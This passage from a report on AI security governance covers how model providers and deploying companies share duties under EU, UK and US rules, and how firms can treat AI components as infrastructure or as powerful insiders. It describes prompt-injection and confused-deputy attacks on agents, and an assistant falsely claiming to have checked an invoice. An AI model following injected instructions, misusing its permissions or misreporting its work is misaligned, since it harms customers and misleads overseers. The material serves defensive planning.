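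### The case for putting more on the deploying company

The deploying company chooses the data, permissions and tools, and knows what its business considers normal. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, uses this to argue that the organisation that authorises an action and bears its consequences should have the final say over it. If an agent asks to change a setting on a live payment system, the model provider sees only a command and can't tell whether the change is routine, whether an outage would stop payments, or who is allowed to approve it.

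Wang uses six criteria to compare giving final authority to the provider with giving it to the deploying organisation. The provider does better only at seeing dangerous new capabilities early. The deploying organisation does better on the other five, including knowing local circumstances, keeping good records and bearing the consequences of a mistake.

Wang alone chose and scored the criteria, and several describe things that a deploying company has almost by definition. The paper also promotes a particular system for approving and recording agents' actions. The scores therefore add little to the argument, but the examples are convincing without them. For example, no provider could know whether a bank has approved the recipient of a confidential file.

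A more serious objection is that deploying companies often lack the control this argument assumes. Wang cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Wang argues from this that deploying companies should have more authority, but the finding could equally justify holding them accountable for less.

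Elsayed and Jones (2026) found similar difficulties when they interviewed ten specialists at companies with growing numbers of agents for *Agentic Explainability at Scale*. Both work for Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI. The specialists described thousands of agents that nobody monitored, and worried that a supplier's agent might connect to other companies' agents without permission. One in healthcare explained that if an employee with access to patient records builds an agent and shares it, a colleague without that access can get the records by asking the agent. A deploying company could prevent this only if it knew the agent existed.

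### Dividing the work by who can do it

Much of the dispute disappears once the two kinds of protection are separate. The provider can make each attack less likely to succeed, while the deploying company can limit the harm from those that do. For repeated attempts to trick the billing company's assistant, the average loss is the number of attempts, multiplied by the share that succeed, multiplied by the refund each one obtains. Here is the result for 500 attempts:

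| Largest refund without approval | 1% of attempts succeed | 0.1% of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $5,000 | $500 |
| $20 | $100 | $10 |

If the provider made its model ten times harder to trick, it would cut the billing company's loss by 90% and reduce its other customers' losses by the same proportion. The billing company could cut its loss by 98% on its own by lowering the refund limit. Both changes together would cut the loss from $5,000 to $10.

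The provider's improvement can't replace the limit, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 500 attempts will succeed. At 0.1% per attempt, the chance is still 39%. When a single success would be disastrous, as it would be if the attacker stole every customer's records, the company can't safely rely on the model to refuse.

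The refund limit can't replace a better model either. Many useful agents have to read private data or change records, and strict limits would defeat their purpose. A company that has limited its agent still benefits from a model that is harder to manipulate, and it needs honest information about how often attacks succeed.

Wang reaches a similar compromise. Providers set minimum safeguards and decide whether a dangerous model should be released at all, while deploying companies decide which actions the model may take on their behalf. CoSAI also shifts responsibility as agents become more independent. When a person starts each action, CoSAI holds the user or the user's organisation primarily accountable. When people approve plans or supervise closely, it holds the application's developer primarily accountable. For agents that mostly act alone, the developer shares primary accountability with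 the agent platform's supplier.

The last step is reasonable if the supplier runs the controls that keep the agent within its limits. If the billing company switches those controls off, or gives the agent a powerful key it doesn't need, the blame shouldn't move to the supplier just because the agent is more independent. The contract should name the controls each side has to maintain.

### What the EU AI Act requires

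Under the EU's AI Act, a company that sells an AI system under its own name is the provider of that system, even if another company trained the model. An organisation that uses the system in its work is a deployer. For example, if a firm sells CV-scoring software that runs on a hosted model, the firm is the system's provider and the employer using it is the deployer. The company that trained the model has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose AI model. A company that builds an AI feature for its own service can be both provider and deployer.

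The Act's main security duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI used in recruitment and credit scoring, as well as safety components of certain regulated products such as machinery. Three articles are especially important for the division of duties:

- **Article 15** requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cyber security. They must resist outsiders' attempts to change their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, the defences must cover corrupted training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't mention prompt injection by name, but a hidden instruction in a CV is an outsider's attempt to change a system's output.
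- **Article 25** covers the supply chain. An organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The article also requires a written agreement between the provider and suppliers of components, covering the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose models are not.
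- **Article 26** tells deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months where they control them.

Article 25 comes closest to making a shared responsibility model compulsory. A firm that sells CV-scoring software could use the article to ask its model provider for test results and warning of changes. But the two companies still have to negotiate the details, and a small firm has little bargaining power against a large model provider.

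These duties are not yet in force. An amendment adopted in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Even then, they won't apply to an ordinary support assistant that answers questions about invoices, though it could expose thousands of customers' records. The Act classifies systems as high-risk by what they are for, not by how much damage an attacker could do with them.

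The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, as Wang notes. These providers must tell companies that build on their models what the models can and can't do. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must also test them adversarially and protect the models and their physical infrastructure. These rules help a deploying company choose a model and understand its limits, but they don't require the model provider to secure the company's data connections or tools.

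### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to most software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether or not they contain AI, and places most of its duties on the manufacturer. The manufacturer is the company that sells the product under its own name, even if it bought many of the parts.

Under Article 13, manufacturers must assess their product's security risks and take care that third-party components, including free and open-source ones, don't compromise the product. A manufacturer that finds a weakness in a component must tell whoever maintains that component and deal with the weakness in its own product. It is therefore not enough for a manufacturer to tell a regulator that a supplier made the component.

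The Act is binding, but its duties apply in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report weaknesses that attackers are actively exploiting and send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about them. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

Under these rules, a model file that a company downloads and ships inside its product looks like a component. A general-purpose model running on another company's machines is harder to classify. The Act covers remote services that a product needs in order to work, if the manufacturer designed them or was responsible for their design, but its introductory text excludes cloud services designed and developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. The manufacturer would still have to consider the hosted model in its risk assessment, because the product could act on whatever the model returns.

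The billing company might also fall outside the Act if it offers its software only through a website. If it sells an app that customers install, the Act covers the app and the company's own remote services that the app needs. Many cloud providers instead have duties under NIS2, the EU's general cyber security directive.

### What British and American guidance asks for

The UK government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025, with 13 principles that range from assessing threats to disposing of old models safely. The code addresses developers, who create or adapt AI; system operators, who put it into use; and data custodians, who control the data the AI relies on. The billing company would probably have all three roles.

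The code addresses model changes, which the interviewees in Australian organisations complained about. Under it, developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. They should also help system operators prepare for changes, for instance by letting them try a new version early. If a developer can't remove a threat, it should tell the system operators so that they can plan for it.

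ETSI, a European standards body, used the code as the basis for a technical specification in 2025 and then for a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard is also voluntary, but if a supplier agrees in a contract to follow it, the customer can enforce that duty.

In the US, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), which is voluntary for companies, advises organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI to monitor risks from suppliers and document who is responsible for managing AI risks. NIST's preliminary Cyber AI Profile adds more specific security advice. In August 2025 NIST also proposed sets of security controls for several uses of AI, including generative AI, single agents and groups of agents.

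The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published advice for both sides in *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023). It tells providers of AI components to take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain. Where providers can't remove a risk, they should warn those users and explain how to use the component safely. This gives providers more responsibility than AWS's division of duties for prompt injection does.

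*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US National Security Agency, CISA and partner agencies, is for organisations that run AI developed by someone else. It advises them to get a threat model from the developer to learn which attacks the developer considered. None of this guidance binds private companies, though customers and government buyers can require it by contract.

| Law or guidance | Whom it names | Is it binding? |
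|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, deployers and component suppliers | Yes, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model providers | Yes, since August 2025 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Mainly manufacturers | Yes, reporting since September 2026 and most duties from December 2027 |
| UK code of practice | Developers, system operators and data custodians | No |
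| ETSI EN 304 223 | The same groups as the UK code | No, unless a contract requires it |
| NIST's framework and profile | Organisations that develop or use AI | No |
| Joint guidance from CISA and partners | AI component providers and organisations that deploy AI | No |

### Duties for companies, but seldom for people

Nearly all these rules assign duties to a company without specifying who inside it must carry them out. The Cyber Resilience Act requires the manufacturer to assess a bought-in component, but the manufacturer can give that work to its purchasing, product or security team. The suppliers' responsibility models have the same limit. AWS makes "the customer" responsible for preventing prompt injection, but that customer may be a company with thousands of employees, and the term doesn't identify which of them is responsible.

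There are partial exceptions. NIS2 requires the management bodies of the organisations it covers to approve and oversee their cyber security measures, and countries must ensure those bodies can be held liable if they fail to do so. NIST wants executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* notes that the person accountable for an organisation's cyber security is typically also accountable for the security of its AI systems. In many companies that would be the CISO.

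These rules make someone senior responsible but don't specify who makes the daily decisions. For example, a board that approves a security policy won't normally set the refund limit for a support assistant.

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These people oversee how the system is used, but they may know nothing about its stored keys or the software that connects it to other systems.

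Article 17 will also require providers of high-risk systems to write down the responsibilities of management and other staff for subjects such as testing, risk management, data and the reporting of serious incidents. The provider can decide whether a product manager, a platform engineer or the CISO is responsible for each subject.

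## Should AI components be treated as infrastructure?

A company that has to divide up this work could start from how it already looks after its infrastructure, the technical services its products need in order to run, such as databases and the login service. Someone keeps a record of each service, decides which programs may connect to it, installs updates, watches for problems and eventually shuts it down. The proposal is to give AI components the same care for as long as they run, not just a security review before release.

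Palo Alto Networks argues in *Are Enterprises Securing the Wrong Layer of AI?* that AI in a company's working systems should carry the same accountability as any other critical system. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for judging whether agents are ready for use, includes the question of whether a company can monitor, test, patch and retire each one.

The proposal lets a company put more effort into protecting some AI components than others, just as it guards a database of bank details more closely than a database of lunch menus. It also doesn't require the platform team to own every AI component.

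### Nine standing duties

| Duty | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|
| Entry in the AI inventory | Nobody remembers a component when its supplier announces a weakness |
| Named owner | A warning waits because everyone expects someone else to act on it |
| Own identity with the fewest permissions it needs | One stolen key or successful prompt injection opens several systems |
| Secure baseline | Each team invents its own defences and forgets some |
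| Retesting after changes | An old approval covers a component that now behaves differently |
| Logs that security staff can read | Misuse passes for normal traffic |
| A way to switch it off or go back | Harm continues while staff look for someone who can stop it |
| Incident plan | Staff destroy evidence or leave a stolen key working |
| Orderly retirement | Old accounts, keys and data stay open to attackers |

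For the billing company's support assistant, the inventory entry would name the owner, the supplier, the model version, the data it reads, and its tools and keys. Such a list soon goes out of date unless somebody compares it with what is running. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK recommend that companies regularly check their register against the live agents and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't on it. Teams then have a reason to register an agent, because it won't work otherwise.

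The agencies also advise companies to use only components whose owner fully understands them and accepts the risks. Nobody fully understands how a language model produces its output, so an owner can meet only part of that standard. But the owner can know what the component can read and do.

An identity is the account a piece of software acts under. If three features share one account, no one can tell from the logs which of them made a request, and cancelling the account's key stops all three. The agencies recommend a separate identity for each agent, keys that expire when a job is done, and access limited to the task. One of their examples of excessive access is a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, not just its user's.

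Narrow permissions for the agent don't solve the whole problem, because the person giving it instructions may have fewer rights than the agent. The agencies describe an agent that can change files on devices across a company because it installs security patches. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. Security specialists call this a confused deputy attack, in which someone uses a program with more rights to do what they can't do themselves.

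Sure therefore treats the user's access and the agent's access separately. The billing company's refund tool should check both that the assistant may issue refunds and that the invoice belongs to the customer in the chat. It should take the customer's identity from the login system, since an attacker may be able to influence anything the model writes.

A secure baseline is the minimum set of controls every component starts with. It might allow only approved tools, cap spending, and make the agent stop and ask a person when a request is unclear. The voluntary European standard in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) is a reasonable starting point, but a company still has to turn its principles into settings.

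The company should retest after any change to the prompt, model, tools, data or permissions. The provider may also change the model without notice, so the company can stay on one model version where the provider allows it, and run the same set of ordinary and hostile requests every week to see whether the results have changed.

The agencies want readable logs of which tools an agent used and what those tools returned. They advise companies to prevent agents from writing to the logs and to require a person to approve any request to delete them. They also warn that agents' logs are long and repetitive. An investigator needs to connect the text the model read, the action it requested and the user it was serving, because each step can look normal on its own, as the attackers' commands did in IBM's penetration tests.

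Switching a component off and returning to an earlier version are different controls. The billing company can restore an old prompt if it kept a copy, but it can restore an old hosted model only if the provider still offers it. The Stack's *Microsoft CEO warns over concentrated AI model dependency, “hollowed out” firms* mentions that the US government forced Anthropic to cut off global access to two of its main models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A company whose product relied on either would have needed a tested replacement or a way to run the product without AI, such as a contact form in place of the support assistant.

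Neither control recovers refunds an attacker has already obtained. The incident plan should cover that recovery and name who cancels the keys, who preserves the logs, and who tells customers and the provider. The agencies advise companies to test such plans before they need them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list incident response for language model systems as an open research problem, so a company shouldn't expect to find a complete procedure to copy.

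Retiring an AI component means cancelling its keys and accounts and dealing with the data it leaves behind, including saved conversations and searchable copies of documents. This duty would have covered the test account at Paradox.ai that stayed open but unused for about six years.

### The argument for standing care

Companies give databases standing care because a database can do serious harm if it fails, and because it can become unsafe after its release. Four claims support extending that care to AI components:

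1. An AI component holds permissions while it reads text from people the company has no reason to trust.
2. Several features may depend on the same component.
3. Its behaviour can change without a code release.
4. The company's ordinary controls don't cover it automatically.

These claims support different duties, so they don't all have to be true of every component. For example, if only one feature uses a component, a tested fallback is less necessary, but the company still has to limit the component's permissions.

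The support assistant can take actions and reads text that outsiders may have written, as does any agent that reads email or web pages. In the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into misusing its permissions. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary one by making it check who is really asking, but a language model has no dependable way to do this. A tool that searches only the company's own help pages and can't take any action has neither the permissions nor the untrusted text.

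Published research may exaggerate how easily attacks succeed. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted the studies cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. In publications devoted to security, attack papers outnumbered defence papers by about two to one. Zhang argues that researchers often test attacks under favourable conditions but expect a defence to work against many models and attackers. Companies also seldom publish their own defences, so the research may make systems look weaker than they are.

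That is a good reason to distrust a success rate reported by a laboratory, but the case for limiting permissions holds even if the rate is low, because an attacker can keep trying.

The agencies illustrate the danger of shared dependence with an invented company whose agent handles purchasing. The company gives the agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents gradually start relying on its results. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

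The example shows how one weakness can spread, but not how often companies build systems this way. Many AI components serve a single feature, so shared dependence is the least general of the four claims. A company can check whether it applies to a component by asking what would stop working if the component disappeared. It should ask the same about the model provider, since ten features with separate owners may all fail together if they use the same provider's model.

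Downloaded models can change between product releases, just as prompts, documents and hosted models can. CNCF, the foundation that oversees Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, warns about model files labelled "latest". The same label may point to a different model next month, so a company that doesn't specify an exact version doesn't control which model it runs.

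Permissions can also become unsafe even if the model doesn't change. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent sorts support requests and looks up customers' accounts. The company adds an outside scheduling program and approves its access at start-up. After an attacker takes over that program, the agent keeps using the old approval, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions at every request would give the company a chance to stop the attacker.

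A fixed model with a fixed prompt and no new documents changes much less, so it needs retesting less often. Databases also change between releases, when somebody edits their settings or grants a new user access. Companies already have procedures for approving such changes, which makes the comparison with infrastructure useful here.

Ordinary infrastructure controls leave gaps when applied to AI components. CNCF describes a chatbot running on Kubernetes where every program is healthy, the logs are clean and users are getting answers. Kubernetes keeps programs running and separate from each other, and it can do both perfectly throughout an attack, but it can't determine whether the chatbot should have accepted a request or whether an answer contains a password.

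CNCF suggests putting a checkpoint in front of the model to inspect requests, answers and tool use. It adds that with hosted services such as ChatGPT and Claude, "these controls are handled for you". That is too reassuring for a company building its own product, since AWS, for example, leaves it to customers to prevent prompt injection. In TechRadar's *Beyond the hype*, the director of AI at the security company AppOmni calls this false comfort "the myth of inherited security".

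Ordinary security controls cover part of the problem. A database can refuse a request from an AI assistant just as it can from any other program, but somebody first has to give the assistant its own account and set its limits.

### A model can't be patched like a database

The maker of a database program can usually patch a flaw once researchers find it, but nobody can patch a model to remove the risk of prompt injection. The Record quotes David C warning that the risk "cannot be fully mitigated with a product or appliance". If standing care meant keeping a component free of known flaws, no one could provide it for a model that reads text from outsiders.

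Testing also has limits. Suppose the billing company's testers try to trick the assistant 300 times and fail every time. If attacks succeeded 1% of the time, there would still be about a 5% chance of that result (0.99³⁰⁰). The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the success rate is below 1%, but not that it is far below. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who made 500 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 attempts with no successes. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the tests resemble what a real attacker would do.

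This objection shows that meeting a baseline or passing a test doesn't make a component safe. But it doesn't defeat the proposal, because most of the nine duties limit or reveal harm rather than repair the model. The company can still lower the refund limit, cancel a key, switch off the assistant or patch the software around the model.

Ongoing care may not be enough for some uses. The six agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, at least until security practices and standards mature. Under that advice, the billing company shouldn't let its assistant read private records and issue refunds at all. Many companies will find the advice too strict, but those that reject it should record that they accept the risk.

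### The danger depends on the use

The same hosted model can suggest help pages in one product and approve payments in another. A platform team could maintain the connection to that model well and still not notice that the second product has no payment limit. Treating "the model" as infrastructure would then give the company a false sense of security.

Palo Alto Networks encourages this mistake when it compares data to fuel and the model to an engine, and urges companies to examine the engine. Examining the model makes sense if it was downloaded. The company says it has found model files that imitated well-known brands and tried to steal passwords or run harmful code, and that some of these files had been downloaded thousands of times. But a clean model file doesn't protect a product if developers connect the model to a tool with too much power.

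Similarly, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that training a model not to repeat private data it has memorised doesn't stop the software from fetching records the user has no right to see.

The reply is to apply the duties to the whole AI component, not just the model. Each use of a model then needs its own inventory entry and test. The billing company might have separate entries for the shared connection to its model provider, the support assistant and the help-page search.

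Even separate entries can miss what happens when permissions combine. Kurtz and Krawiecka point out in *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) that an agent may take several steps, each with permission, and reach a result that nobody approved. For example, an assistant allowed to read customer records and send email could send those records to a stranger. The reviewer has to consider both permissions together, along with the feature's purpose, which a team that looks after only the infrastructure often doesn't know.

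### Central control can slow teams down

If every new prompt has to wait for a central committee, product teams will look for ways around it. The company could end up with good records of its approved components while the number of hidden ones grows. This worry is realistic, since Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed leaders of Australian organisations and found shadow AI, the use of unapproved AI tools, at nearly all of them. The finding doesn't show that strict controls caused the problem, because staff also use unapproved tools when a company has no controls or offers nothing suitable.

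AppOmni's director of AI says in TechRadar that subject experts and security teams should be able to veto a release. That may be right for an agent that moves money, but a veto over every small change would delay work that the security team has no time to examine.

Speed and security often conflict for a single feature, though Palo Alto Networks says they "are not opposing forces". Shared components can reduce the total time spent on review across many features. Suppose a full review of one feature takes 15 working days. The company could instead spend 30 days reviewing a shared connection with built-in logging and limits, then two days checking each feature that uses it.

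| Features | Separate full reviews | Shared connection plus short checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 days | 34 days |
| 3 | 45 days | 36 days |
| 12 | 180 days | 54 days |

With these numbers, the shared connection saves time from the third feature on. It saves no time if most features need unusual data or tools, because a two-day check would then be too shallow.

Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) recommends giving staff approved spaces in which to experiment. Such a space is safe only if it is separate from the business. Palo Alto Networks' article recounts a call at a very large software company in which an AI researcher said the security discussion didn't apply because the team was only experimenting. When questioned, the researcher agreed that the team took models from outside, trained them on customer data and ran them in the company's cloud. Most of the nine duties therefore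 applied to the team's work, though an experiment with invented data and no working keys could reasonably skip them.

### Application security already does much of this

A good security team already keeps inventories, limits permissions, reads logs and plans for incidents. The six agencies agree that companies should manage AI within their existing security programmes. They describe AI systems as "fundamentally IT systems", exposed to many of the same threats as other software. The Paradox.ai incident involved a default password, and the Salesloft incident involved stolen keys. Security teams knew how to deal with both problems long before language models.

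This objection is mostly right. It rules out a separate AI security department with its own inventory and incident process, because some problems would then span two departments. So a company with poor basic security should improve it before buying special defences for models.

But a company can have good application security and still leave gaps, because its procedures may begin only when somebody releases code or signs a contract, and adding a new prompt may involve neither. A standard design review may also leave out prompt injection, as one method did when Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tested it. The agencies themselves say that rules made for people don't always work for agents, and that security tools for agents are incomplete. The existing security programme is the right place for the nine duties, but it needs new triggers for review, new tests and more detailed logs.

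### Many of the advocates sell the tools

Palo Alto Networks and AppOmni sell security products, and CNCF wrote its article with two software companies, Cloudsmith and MetalBear. Their interests are clearest in the numbers they choose. Palo Alto Networks says that security chiefs often believe they have a few hundred models, while scans find tens of thousands. At one financial institution, it says, the count exceeded the estimate by more than 90,000.

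Those scans covered cloud storage, developers' computers and stores of packaged software, so they probably counted many copies and abandoned experiments. Few companies could have 90,000 AI components inside products. The figure supports keeping an inventory, but it is a poor guide to how many entries are needed.

Organisations with nothing to sell recommend similar precautions. The six agencies ask for a register, risk ownership, limited permissions, readable logs, testing, a way to return to an earlier version and an incident plan. ETSI's standard adds the disposal of old data and models. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six, also suggests steps against prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* lists them, starting with making developers and security staff aware of the problem.

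Several of the duties, such as naming an owner, lowering a refund limit or deleting an old account, take staff time but need no new product. The agencies' agreement on the duties is still expert judgement. None of them compared companies that carry out the duties with similar companies that don't, so nobody knows how much harm the whole set prevents.

### The model as a powerful insider

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive proposed a different comparison. Nadella (2026), in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, argues that companies should treat the most advanced models as they treat powerful people inside the organisation. He reasons that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control, so his argument doesn't assume that the models are malicious. Companies already handle this risk with staff by confirming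 who they are, limiting what they can do and recording their actions.

Nadella wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". Under his approach, a model may propose an action, but software outside the model decides whether to allow it. He traces this to a security principle from the 1970s, that a program must not be able to bypass or alter whatever enforces its permissions. He also says a company remains responsible for what a model does on its behalf, whatever assurances the provider gives.

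Nadella said in Sydney in November that every model and agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, compares this to a bank's register of who may approve what. A bank doesn't let analysts sign for its money just because they are brilliant, but companies often give a model that kind of authority on the strength of its ability when they connect it to a payment system.

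Nadella lists seven principles, and several overlap with the nine duties. He wants constant testing of the whole system, including after changes, and records that nobody can secretly alter. He compares containment to an emergency brake that lets an authorised person stop a model in the middle of a task. Constantin's (2026) news report on the essay puts the brake in its headline, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*. Nadella also says that after a failure, companies should tell the people affected and share which controls failed.

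The usual care given to infrastructure would be most likely to leave out the principles about trusting a model's account of its own work. Nadella says that no model should check its own work, and that an audit must not depend on the model under audit. He wants models to show their reasoning in readable text, but accepts that this text may not reflect what produced the answer. For example, the support assistant might write that it checked an invoice when it never called the invoice tool. Records made by the surrounding software would show that the call never happened.

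A second model can help with checking, but it helps less if it misses the same attacks as the first. If each model misses 10% of attacks independently, only 1% get past both, but if the same tricks fool both models, 10% still get through. Nadella warns that a company can end up with one opaque model monitoring another.

The two comparisons make different duties easy to remember. The table is a judgement about what each one brings to mind:

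| Duty | Compared with infrastructure | Compared with an insider |
|---|---|---|
| AI inventory | Shows which features depend on the component | Shows what authority each agent has |
| Named owner | Every service needs someone in charge | Easily overlooked, because employees answer for their own actions |
| Identity and permissions | Draws attention to who can connect to it | Draws attention to what it can do, and for whom |
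| Secure baseline | Standard settings for every component | Easily reduced to written rules that a model may not follow |
| Retesting after changes | Part of managing updates | Easily overlooked, because a person isn't replaced overnight |
| Logs | Often limited to faults and speed | A record of actions and who authorised them |
| Switching off or going back | Includes restoring an earlier version | Includes stopping a task halfway |
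| Incident plan | Centres on restoring the service | Centres on investigating actions and telling those affected |
| Retirement | Includes stored data and old software | Includes cancelling access, as when someone leaves |
| Independent checking (not among the nine) | Easily overlooked | Central |

Nadella's own list avoids some of the gaps in the last column because it includes testing after changes. But most people will remember "treat it like an employee," which is misleading about responsibility. A company can't discipline a model for misusing access the way it can discipline an employee, so a person still has to answer for what the model was allowed to do.

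Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the comparison. Its Agent 365 suite includes one product that manages identities and access and another that labels the data agents create, according to Business Insider's *Satya Nadella says AI agents should be treated like employees* (2026). Still, government agencies support much of the advice. They too warn that an attacker can use a compromised agent as an insider, with legitimate access and behaviour that appears normal.

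Treating an AI component as infrastructure is enough for a search tool that reads only public help pages. For an agent that can move money or open private records, the company should keep the nine duties, add independent checking, and plan for the possibility that the agent will misuse permissions it legitimately holds.

A company can give its AI components narrower roles than it gives its employees. Smith points out in an online forum comment that a person would quit if the job were to repeat one small step a thousand times and ask permission each time. Companies give employees broad roles partly for that reason, but software doesn't need them. A billing company, for example, could have one model read a customer's message with no tools at all and return only an invoice number and a reason for the refund. Ordinary code would then check that the invoice belongs to that customer and that the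 amount is within the limit. An instruction hidden in the message could still make the model return a false reason, but it couldn't reach another customer's records or raise the limit.

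## Who inside the company should carry each duty?

The nine standing duties need different skills, so several teams will do the work. The company still has to decide who can stop a release and who signs off on the remaining risk. Companies and their advisers describe five main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who can stop a release | Who signs the risk acceptance | Companies it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
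| Security team owns the risk | Security team | CISO | Those with few AI features |
| Product team owns the risk | Executive in charge of the product | The same executive | Software companies with many product teams |
| Head of AI security coordinates | Depends on the powers of the post | Should be the product's executive | Large companies with many AI projects |
| Platform team offers one approved route to models | Platform team, by refusing access | Platform lead for the shared connection, product's executive for each use | Those with three or more similar features |
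| Committee decides | The committee | An executive it advises | Large or heavily regulated companies |

The last column is a judgement. Most of the evidence comes from companies describing their own practice, and none of it compares the number of successful attacks under each arrangement.

### The security team can block a release

A product team sends the AI feature's design, prompt, tools and permissions to the security team before release. A security engineer examines them, tries to break the feature and lists what has to change. The feature goes live once the product team has fixed everything on the list or the CISO has signed off on the items left unfixed.

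The main advantage is that the reviewer has no stake in the release date, and the main drawback is the queue. If a security team can finish four reviews a month and product teams submit five, 12 features will be waiting after a year, and a new one will wait three months. AWS had this problem with its compulsory reviews, because its teams were building more products than its security engineers could examine.

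Product teams may avoid a review that takes too long. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) summarises interviews that AWS held with 154 executives at 128 organisations. Some of these organisations used a process designed for six-month IT projects to review work that takes days. When approval for a two-week experiment takes a month, some teams stop asking for it. The interviews don't show how often this happens, and AWS benefits when customers adopt AI quickly.

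A CISO who takes the blame for every breach but gets no credit for a successful launch has a reason to refuse risks the company would be better off taking. The product team has the opposite incentive, to skip a review that would protect the whole company.

The arrangement works best where one or two reviewers can know every AI feature. A larger company could reserve it for its most dangerous features, such as agents that move money.

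### The product team owns the risk

In this arrangement, the security team gives advice, and the executive in charge of the product decides whether to follow it. A release can go ahead the same day, and the executive who accepts the risk knows what the feature is worth and can order changes to it.

A team that would pay only a tenth of a loss has little reason to delay a launch to prevent it. The person who signs off should therefore have a budget that includes both the feature's income and most of its possible losses. This will usually be an executive above the product manager.

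AWS makes its service teams "fully responsible" for the security of what they deliver, but they can't launch without an independent review by a security engineer. To shorten the queue for reviews, AWS trained volunteer developers inside the teams as Security Guardians. A Guardian starts the threat modelling while the team is still designing the product, makes sure the team builds the defences it has planned, and checks that the review documents are complete before the security engineer receives them.

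AWS reported in 2023 that reviews under this programme produced 22.5% fewer findings of medium or high severity and took 26.9% less time. These are the best figures for any of the five arrangements, but they have several weaknesses:

- AWS didn't publish the number of reviews or explain how it made the comparison.
- Guardians volunteer, so their teams may have been more careful to begin with.
- A shorter review may find fewer problems because the reviewer spends less time looking.
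- The programme covers all kinds of software, and the figures predate most of today's agents.

Product ownership of the risk suits a company with many product teams and enough engineers who understand security. Without those engineers, the executive would sign off on risks that nobody on the team could explain.

### A head of AI security coordinates

A head of AI security receives each proposed release, decides which specialists should examine it, and tracks weaknesses that teams haven't fixed. Whether this person can refuse a release depends on the company.

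If the company hasn't decided who accepts the security risk of an AI feature, the feature can go live without anyone accepting it. The product manager may think the head of AI security approved the feature, while the head of AI security thinks the job was only to arrange the review. The company can avoid this by having the executive responsible for the product sign the risk acceptance, with the security head's written opinion attached.

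At most large companies with a head of AI security, that person also does another job. *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* (Coker, 2026) quotes Steve Martano of the recruiter Artico Search as saying that companies want leaders who can bridge technical security, risk and compliance and also understand the business. Even someone with those skills can't follow dozens of agents closely while doing another job.

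In 2024, Microsoft appointed deputy CISOs, including one for AI, and set up a Cybersecurity Governance Council. The deputies work with product and engineering leaders. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Names Deputy CISOs, Governance Council to Manage Security Push* lists gaming, cloud security and government systems among the other areas with a deputy. A colleague of Microsoft's CISO told SecurityWeek that it was "not humanly possible" for one CISO to cover everything, and that each deputy is in effect the CISO for an area.

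Microsoft's example shows how a very large company can divide the job, but not whether dividing it this way has reduced attacks. A company with five AI features could give the coordinating work to a security engineer it already employs.

### A platform team offers one approved route

Coordination takes less effort if the usual defences are already in place. A platform team can run a gateway, software that connects all the company's products to their models. Each product team registers its feature and gets a separate key. The gateway records every request, limits spending and allows only approved models. A simple feature that uses public data and has no tools can go live once it has a key, while anything riskier goes to a security review.

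The platform lead takes formal responsibility for weaknesses in the gateway, and the product's executive does so for what the feature does with the model. AWS's *Distribute security ownership* recommends a similar split, applying the shared responsibility model inside the company with the cloud team as the supplier and the application teams as the customers.

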